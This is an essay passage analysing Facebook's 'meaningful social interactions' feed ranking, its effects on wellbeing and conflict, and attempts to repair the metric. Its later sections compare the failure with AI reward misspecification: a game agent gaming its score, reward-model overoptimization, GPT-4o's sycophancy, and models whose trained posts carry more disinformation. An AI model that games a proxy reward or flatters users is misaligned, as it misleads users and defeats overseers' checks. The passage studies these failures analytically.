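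Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely have found clearer effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues randomly assigned some users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users' wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations (plausible range 0.01 to 0.17), and they knew less about the news. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found the same pattern during the 2022 French presidential election.

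The largest study of this kind, part of the 2020 project with Meta, included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In a 2025 paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported that six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with one week away. The gain for Instagram was 0.04.

Meta had run a smaller test itself. Filings in a US lawsuit against the company, made public in November 2025, describe a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta dropped the research because it disliked the results. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. The method does have a weakness, shared by all of these studies, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who expect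 to feel better without it may report that they do.

These studies test Facebook as a whole. Someone who leaves gives up the arguments, the family photos, the videos, the advertisements and the habit of checking a phone in bed, and gets back the time they took. Any of these changes could explain the gain. The 2018 study also took place about ten months after the MSI announcement, so it can't show whether leaving would have helped people more or less under the old ranking. To find out, researchers would have needed to run the same experiment in 2017 and compare the gains.

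A change to the ranking could improve wellbeing by more than quitting Facebook does, even if quitting improves it by only 0.06 or 0.09. That small net effect could combine larger harms and benefits that a better formula might separate. Suppose that arguments on Facebook lower a user's wellbeing by 0.20 and contact with friends raises it by 0.12. Leaving would improve wellbeing by 0.08, but a ranking that removed the arguments and kept the contact with friends would improve it by 0.20.

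### What experiments on individual users miss

A holdout test assumes that the new ranking affects only the people who have it. This is false on a social network, because users read what other users write. One Polish party told Facebook that it had responded to MSI by making most of its posts negative. Since the party writes only one set of posts, its followers in both groups would see the negative ones.

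As a hypothetical example, if the party's new tone lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, and the new ranking lowers it by a further 0.01 for those who have it, Juan's wellbeing falls by 0.06 in total. A test that compares him with the holdout group will measure only the 0.01 drop.

Benefits can leak between the groups in the same way. If the new ranking puts Saanvi's marathon post at the top of her friends' feeds, she gets more comments from people she is close to, even if she is in the holdout group. That is the kind of contact with the best evidence of benefit. The 2018 survey might therefore have missed some of the good that MSI did as well as some of the harm.

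Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms' long-running experiments measure effects on the people who view posts, but not on those who write them or on viewers' friends. They add that many publishers say they react to ranking changes in ways these experiments don't capture. Experiments on Facebook users also leave out people who have never had an account, such as a Spanish voter who is still affected if parties there campaign more harshly.

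Messing, a former Facebook researcher, describes a related gap in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). Facebook also suggests friends, pages and groups, and these suggestions affect which posts are available to be ranked. An experiment that changes only the order of the feed leaves that influence in place for everyone. He also considers the 2020 data too noisy to detect small effects that might build up over time. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a commentary on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, makes the same criticism with figures. It compares predicted effects of 0.02 standard deviations or smaller on the survey questions with standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, of 0.01 or more. Even in the best case, such an experiment would detect an effect of 0.02 only about half the time.

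Short tests can also give the wrong direction for an effect. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality rules, such as those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A two-week launch test would have favored the worse feed, and a six-month holdout might have missed the reversal.

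Experiments could deal with some of these problems by assigning whole communities instead of individuals. Facebook could have introduced MSI in some countries a year before others, then compared what parties and publishers posted in each and how people felt, including people who don't use the site. With only a few dozen countries to compare, this test would be far less precise than a survey of 100,000 users, and elections or recessions could make the results harder to interpret. But it would measure the effects that reach everyone at once.

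The evidence that engagement ranking shifts feeds toward conflict is fairly strong, and it agrees with the internal memos on outrage, although none of these experiments isolates the effect of the 2018 weights. The evidence that MSI lowered wellbeing is much weaker. It consists of surveys with no comparison group, and the holdout test found no change in wellbeing. That result also gives no support to Facebook's original claim that the new ranking would make its two billion users better off.

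## Repairing the objective: what was changed and what it cost

Facebook began changing MSI within months of its launch, and the first repair addressed a drop in usage. In April 2018, Metz reports, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. They proposed giving it less influence and recommending more video, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of the two in 11 countries. The mixture brought back some of the passive viewing that Zuckerberg had set out to reduce.

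Repairs aimed at conflict and false content took longer. Facebook changed the points, filtered out some interactions, stopped using the score for certain subjects, and added measures not based on interactions. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) offers a way to judge such changes. He separates choosing a metric that corresponds to the goal from stopping people from gaming it. To prevent gaming, he suggests keeping the metric secret, randomizing parts of it, using several measures at once, or specifying some of it after people have acted.

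### Changing the points

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Hagey and Horwitz report his argument that harmful and misleading posts could spread this way, "often before we can catch it". By the first half of 2020 the company had cut the points for a reshare to 1.5, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Significant reshares and significant comments had each earned 30 points in 2018, and comments kept their high weight.

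Narayanan thinks this repair may have backfired, as the original change did. It gave posts that draw comments an advantage over everything else, and divisive posts reliably draw comments. He quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said staff would "intentionally post content that would be divisive" for this reason.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Juan has a rumour waiting that he is likely to pass on, and a quarrel that he is likely to join. If a significant comment was still worth 30 points in 2020, their scores from comments and reshares changed like this:

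| Post | Chance of a reshare | Chance of a comment | Score in 2018 | Score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 4% | 1% | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Quarrel | 1% | 3% | 1.20 | 0.92 |

The rumour loses about three quarters of its score, as the designers wanted. The quarrel loses only a quarter and moves to the top.

Narayanan presents this as a likely consequence but has no measurement of it. Incivility rose in the 2020 experiment that removed reshares from people's feeds, but this gives him only weak support, because cutting the points for reshares is a much milder change than removing them.

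Facebook also cut the points for the "angry" reaction from 5 to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for around 1 October 2020, to zero. A July 2020 planning document quoted by Metz shows that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". According to Nieman Lab, company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

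Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero is the clearest case of a repair that did the company no harm it could measure. But the repair was narrow, because someone furious about a post could still write a long comment, which added far more to the post's score than the reaction ever had. The zero weight also applies equally to anger at a slur and anger at a real injustice the post exposed.

### Filtering what counts

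A second approach keeps the point values the same but stops certain interactions from earning points. Silverman and Huang (2017) announced in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, a month before MSI, that the company would demote posts such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!". Staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts by hand to train a model to recognise engagement bait. The October 2020 changes added a filter for what employees called "bad interactions", including deleted comments and single-character comments.

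These filters remove noise more than conflict. Single-character comments had never counted as significant. A deleted comment is more informative because somebody wanted it gone, but a paragraph-long insulting comment still earns full points if it stays up.

Roose and colleagues describe a Facebook model that found "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke a flood of hateful comments, and moved them down the feed. The company used it only in groups, not on Pages. Two people familiar with the discussions said the policy team had concluded that a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this. He said the model could unfairly penalize publishers for what their followers wrote, and that a hostile outsider could get a Page demoted by spamming it with toxic comments.

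Rosen's last point is serious, because any penalty based on comments gives a publisher's rivals a reason to leave nasty ones. A safer design would discount the hateful comments and leave the post with whatever points its other comments earn. Facebook had begun collecting ratings that it could have used to build a score that distinguished insults from condolences. In 2019 it asked users in 20 countries whether a comment they had just read was of high or low quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that the answers tracked Facebook's measures of bullying and incivility, and that models trained on the answers performed well in languages other than English.

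### Dropping the score for some subjects

In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the downstream MSI boost for civic and health posts, after early tests of the change showed less false content. It did not extend the change to all subjects because Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI.

The company went further with politics in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal description of the new rule for civic posts: "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" based on a predicted comment or share. Backstrom, the vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement signals had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank civic and health posts differently from other posts.

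After a bad signal is removed, the software still needs some other way to order posts. A later *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible To Do Well*, found that Zuckerberg and the board had chosen the bluntest option, demoting "sensitive" topics as far as possible. The flow of less trustworthy content then increased. Demoting posts by subject treats a careful report and a rumour alike. It may also have reduced how much ordinary journalism readers saw, since *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became less visible on the site over those years.

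### Adding a second measurement

In 2020, some Facebook teams tried to bring users' own judgements into the ranking of political content by adding a prediction of whether a user would call a post "worth your time". Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. That is a substantial gain from a question that doesn't mention accuracy, although 15 days is too short to show how publishers would respond.

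After the "good for the world" surveys, a Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team's summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Facebook approved a second version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in the feed than the first version did, but it did not reduce sessions. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

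After the November 2020 election, one of Facebook's "break-glass" measures gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible and hyperpartisan Pages less so. At a staff meeting, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

A later test suggests that such trade-offs depend on the signal used in ranking. In 2022 Facebook built a model to predict whether a user would dislike a post, using light negative feedback such as clicks on the X in a post's corner. Using the model in ranking raised the share of people who found posts worth their time by 3.3% and the share who said posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. But few people give such feedback, and some report or block content to hurt an opponent.

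### A patch or a new measurement

The reweighting, the filters and the exclusions were all patches that changed how Facebook used the interactions it already recorded. If Juan leaves a long comment on a quarrel and regrets the exchange an hour later, no choice of point values will reveal his regret, but asking him might. A new measurement can provide evidence that contradicts the interaction data, so it can expose a post that scores well but does harm.

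Such contradictions are common. When Meta introduced its Show More/Show Less buttons in 2022, its engineers wrote that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a video recommender that lists each user's inferred interests in plain words so that the user can correct them. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without personal interest.

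A new metric can still fail to measure the target. Cunningham and colleagues report that survey answers depend heavily on wording. For example, people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". Almost everyone picks 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was useful for justifying demotions to the public but weak as an independent check on them.

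### Ranking trained on surveys

Meta now uses survey answers much more widely, mainly to recommend videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Very few people see the question, so a small model learns to predict the answer for everyone else. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of actions such as likes and shares. Videos with high predicted answers get a modest boost, and those with low ones move down.

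When the older rule of thumb predicted that a video matched a user's interests, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the survey model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. TikTok reports a similar pattern. After it launched a model trained on surveys about unwanted content, described in *USM* (2024), user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

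These are real gains in how well videos suit people, but they don't show whether users feel less lonely. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) moved further from wellbeing in another Meta paper, *Retentive Relevance*, by asking viewers how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". With the 63,708 answers, they predicted who would come back the next day with 83% accuracy, up from 78% without them. Answers to "worth your time" added nothing to the prediction.

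That comparison can be read as favoring the older question. A survey that predicts return visits is more useful to a company that wants them, but one that doesn't may be measuring something else users care about, or may just be noisy. In a 14-day test, ranking with the new question raised visits per user by 0.03% and cut reported content by 1.36%. The researchers say their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

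### Approval across political divides

A ranking system can also consider who likes a post, as well as how many people do. Suppose one post gets 90 likes from Republicans and 10 from Democrats, while another gets 40 from each. Adding the likes favors the first post, 100 to 80. Multiplying the two groups' likes favors the second, 1,600 to 900, because a post can then score well only if both sides approve of it. An insult aimed at one party then loses its advantage, however many people enjoy it.

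An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter used a similar principle to choose which fact-checking notes to display, and its researchers found that the chosen notes were more helpful and better at correcting false beliefs.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of such ideas on working platforms. The researchers recruited 9,386 people in the United States, using a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that defied political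 stereotypes, and a fourth added reliable news. In the fifth, called Diverse Approval, a language model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a political post valuable, and the software replaced posts that failed this test.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change reversed about two and a half years of widening.

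The effect on usage differed by platform. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Over a year, that is a little over two hours less on Facebook and just under two hours more on X. A change meant to reduce conflict therefore need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing did not change.

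Diverse Approval alone did not produce a statistically significant fall in polarization, though with 1,433 people in that group a small effect would be easy to miss. The researchers expect larger effects if platforms adopt these rankings themselves, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and because creators would adapt to the new incentives. Adaptation could also undermine the rankings, because once creators know that the software favors posts both parties like, some will write bland posts and others will look for phrasing that the language model will score highly.

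### When the survey becomes the objective

Survey answers are another proxy, and a company can over-optimize them too. A feed ranks posts by predicted answers, and one platform in the workshop said that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. By the formula used earlier for the top of a ranking, the 5% of posts with the best predicted answers would get real answers 0.41 standard deviations above average. This is a worthwhile gain, but perfect predictions would give 2.06. If the answers in turn had a correlation of 0.2 with the posts' effect on wellbeing (an invented figure), the same posts' effect on wellbeing would be only about 0.08 standard deviations above average. Manheim warns that even this may be optimistic, because predictions can correlate with answers, and answers with wellbeing, without predictions correlating with wellbeing at all.

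Optimizing harder for survey ratings can also reverse their link to wellbeing. If Juan gives top marks to a video of a rescued dog, the feed might show him forty more. He would rate each one highly, since the survey asks about one video at a time, but he might have been happier if he had stopped after ten. Bakhshi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which measures the value of a single recommendation but not of the whole session.

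The published tests are poorly suited to detecting this. Meta's main evidence of satisfaction is a rise in survey ratings, which are close to what the model was trained to raise. Bakhshi and colleagues found less negative feedback, but their model used past negative feedback as an input. A more convincing check would be a survey question that is never used in ranking, such as whether people felt closer to their friends that week. Even that measure would become less reliable, though more slowly, if teams had to improve it before they could launch anything.

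### Strategies against gaming

Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the drawbacks of each strategy. Secrecy is hard to maintain when a metric stays in use, as it was with MSI. Surveys are harder to game because the software picks at random which views to ask about, so a publisher can't easily arrange for friendly people to answer.

Combining several measures helps only if they can't all be gamed in the same way. Manheim compares adding measures that share a weakness to testing students in more subjects when the problem is that they cheat on tests. MSI looked diverse because it counted likes, reactions, comments and reshares, but one provocative post could collect all of them. Adding a survey prediction or approval from both parties does diversify the score, because posts that get comments by starting arguments often do poorly on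 the new measure.

Randomizing the weights between users or from week to week would keep publishers from tuning their posts to one formula. Facebook tested MSI at three strengths on some users before the launch, but it did so to choose a setting, not to prevent gaming. Randomizing would also let Facebook see which formula left people better off. However, some publishers would lose readers by chance and would reasonably call it unfair.

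Specifying the metric afterwards would have suited Facebook, which already reset its weights every half-year. It could have announced that it would set the next weights from surveys of how the last six months of posts had affected people. A publisher that relied on outrage would then expect to lose its advantage. Manheim objects that the feedback arrives late and that whoever picks the weights can show favoritism.

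He also suggests limiting how far anyone can maximize a metric. Bakhshi and colleagues' system does this in part by giving a video a fixed boost once its predicted answer passes a threshold, with nothing more for higher predictions. Facebook could have capped the MSI points any post earned from comments. In the earlier example, the quarrel outscored the family photo 2.55 to 1.15, and cutting the reshare weight to 1.5 would have lowered the quarrel's score only to 2.27. With comment points also capped at 0.60, the quarrel scores 1.07 and the photo ranks first.

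I chose that cap to fit those two posts. A real cap would also hold back the occasional thread in which a hundred friends console someone.

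## Comparing the failure with reward misspecification in AI training

AI researchers were treating social media feeds as an alignment problem before Frances Haugen's documents became public. Around 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that improving feeds would be good practice for alignment, the task of making highly capable AI systems act as people want. Facebook and YouTube already had billions of users, so researchers could quickly test new ways of learning what people value. Intelligence agencies and marketers also constantly try to manipulate feeds, which makes feeds a hard test for any method. But Vendrov and Nixon warned that if methods that worked on feeds failed on more capable systems, people might trust those systems too much. In October 2021, while newspapers were reporting on Haugen's documents, they added a note conceding that the evidence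 of concrete harm from feeds was "quite weak and speculative".

In a 2020 essay for the Partnership on AI, Jonathan Stray presented MSI as a well-documented example of a company trying to build wellbeing into an optimizing system. He called the general problem "narrow alignment" and thought it much easier than aligning future general-purpose AI, because people can watch how today's systems behave and change the objective when it goes wrong. His main criticism was that Facebook had published no evaluation. The only result he could find was a business figure for a related change to video, which had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

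The leaks later provided part of the missing evaluation, including the holdout survey that found no difference in wellbeing. They also make him seem a little too optimistic, because Facebook's staff took about two years to cut the points for a reshare even though they could watch the feed and change the weights whenever they liked.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". The newsletter jasmi.news quoted the tweet in 2025, after OpenAI's chatbot had begun flattering its users.

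*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) defines functional misalignment as a mismatch between what a system optimizes, which is behaviour it can predict, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman proposes three causes. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so software trained on behaviour mostly learns those reactions. The feed then influences what people do next, which becomes new training data. Across millions of users, these loops produce effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups.

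As evidence for the loops, Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Different songs became hits in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality predicted its popularity poorly. Facebook's comment counts have a similar weakness, since some threads are busy partly because the feed put them near the top. The point about quick reactions applies less well to MSI, since a long comment takes more effort than a click, though people also write long comments in anger and regret them later.

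*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) groups engagement-ranked feeds with flattering chatbots as systems that optimize an objective without any means of questioning it. Chang argues that the feeds' objective is too short-term and leaves out people it affects, including those who never use the site.

These are all arguments by analogy. How well they apply to MSI depends on what happened in particular AI systems.

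### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent, a program that learns which actions to take, playing a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

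The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people, but watching the boat for a minute was enough to correct that. OpenAI suggested that the agent could instead learn from recordings of human players, or that people could rate its attempts, and thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.

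In the boat-racing game, the score was a reasonable proxy for winning when humans played, because they were trying to win anyway and hit targets along the way. Similarly, comments were a reasonable proxy for friendship because, before Facebook pushed for more of them, many came from friends who already had something kind to say. In both cases the link between the proxy and the goal depended on how people were behaving, and optimization changed that behavior. But wellbeing is harder to check than whether a boat has finished a race, because it isn't visible in a feed.

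### Reward models and the cost of optimizing too far

Because most chatbots have no game score to learn from, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, which is a proxy for human judgment. Meta's small model for predicting survey answers about Reels does a similar job.

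*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimize such a proxy too heavily. Having people judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers.

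The researchers then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the chatbot so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

They compared both methods by distance, d, which measures how far the optimized chatbot's answers have moved from the original's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) If the gold reward, R, starts at zero, it follows these curves:

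best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the losses build up. Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the chatbot is no better than when it started, and after that it is worse. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the chatbot is back to its starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance.

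Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values). The best-of-n curve then gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance, d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the gain, and choosing from more than about 150 makes the result worse. But the proxy score keeps rising roughly in line with d, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout. Juan's thousand posts followed the same pattern as the feed became more selective.

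Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the gold reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, the kind that put arguments at the top of Juan's feed. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. They had seen chatbots write very long answers when short ones would do. Facebook's five-token rule for "significant" comments relied on a similar assumption about length.

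Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model's labels. In real training, the labels may also differ from what people want, and the researchers describe leaving this out as their experiment's main limitation. Most of MSI's trouble came from this second gap, because the error was in the points assigned to interactions, not in the predictions. The curve describes well how such a failure develops, but a better prediction model, the most reliable remedy in the experiment, would not have fixed MSI.

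### What researchers have found since

Overoptimization also happens in some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

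Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of human feedback. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance squared. Optimizing beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks a loss. Because M is inside a logarithm, more data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 22%. In their experiments, where a large model supplied the preferences, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation.

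Collecting fresh feedback repeatedly can help more than collecting one larger batch. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Two rounds add 0.69βd and four add 1.39βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. Facebook had the same opportunity because it reset its weights every half-year, but a reset counts as a new round only if it uses new evidence about the target.

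Checking a proxy before optimizing it can also mislead. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, some giving only a verdict and others writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But story-writing models trained with the verdict-only judges were better in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one case, the model trained with a reasoning judge reached a quality rating of 803 and later fell to 501, while the model trained with a verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

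The researchers caution that the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and that another AI model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories. A follow-up with a different model as the reference was inconclusive. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who, like Facebook, sets point values from small tests and applies them to a whole feed.

The most direct safeguard is to keep measuring the target during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward favored surface features of an answer. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The researchers could plot the two together because they could measure the true reward. Facebook could have plotted MSI against survey answers, but its own experiments showed that wellbeing surveys are too noisy to follow from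 week to week.

### The flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the chatbot was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

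OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

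An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose Juan asks whether a café serving soggy cereal is a good business idea. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If a thumbs-up has a weight of 0.5, the honest reply scores higher on average, 1.10 to 0.95. If the weight is 1.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.85 to 1.70. Training can therefore reward flattery without anyone intending it, just as Facebook's metric could reward quarrels although nobody assigned points to them.

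(A real user did ask about a "soggy cereal cafe", as a joke, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".)

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the update got through testing. Engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful of the best on some users. One, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, then tried it and said it felt off, but the company released it anyway. In its own account, OpenAI also says it launched the update because users had responded well, and calls this "the wrong call".

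The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Either way, OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy and could be compared with the favorable numbers. It had already told its models to avoid sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

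Users began complaining and posting examples right away. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good.

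OpenAI withdrew the extreme version within days, but the milder one it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, Altman had been receiving puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The restored version stayed in place for months, until the less flattering GPT-5 became the default in August.

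The amount of harm the flattery caused is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The cases span several versions of the model and have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the crises the flattery caused. An earlier study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, but people who were struggling may have used it more.

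Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested that its replacement was cold. It estimated that about 100,000 people still used the older model every day. The protesters' attachment to GPT-4o, like Facebook users' enjoyment of partisan posts, is hard to interpret because it may be a sign that the model was good for them, or only that they liked it.

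### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a language model learns to compete for attention. They had two open models, Qwen and Llama, sell products, campaign for political candidates, and write social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate, or article, a model wrote competing messages. Another AI model played twenty people with different backgrounds, who chose the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the first model on the winners.

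The trained Qwen model's posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which would be about 17 and 49 posts on the 1,024 test articles. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. The models produced disinformation even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

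Such increases appeared in nine of ten comparisons, covering misleading sales pitches, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Some were tiny, such as the rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in 1,024. The exception was Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% as engagement rose. So competing for attention does not have to produce falsehoods, and the outcome depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

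A simulated audience may also differ from a real one. El and Zou checked this only for Llama's sales pitches, where real people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. They found the disinformation by having a stronger model compare each message with its source, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. The simulated readers could not have detected the disinformation because they saw the posts but not the articles. Training on more information about these readers did not help. When El and Zou also trained Qwen to predict the readers' thoughts about each post, disinformation rose by 189%, compared with 139% for training on the winning posts alone.

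In this experiment the models act as publishers, not as the feed. They learn what wins, as BuzzFeed and the Polish parties said they had, and the results support those accounts of the pressure. The parties may have been blaming rivals or excusing themselves, but that doubt doesn't apply to the models' results.

### A reward that favored goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed several "goblins" and "gremlins" in its replies asked colleagues to include those words in their investigation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. Nobody was much alarmed until the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4 a few months later.

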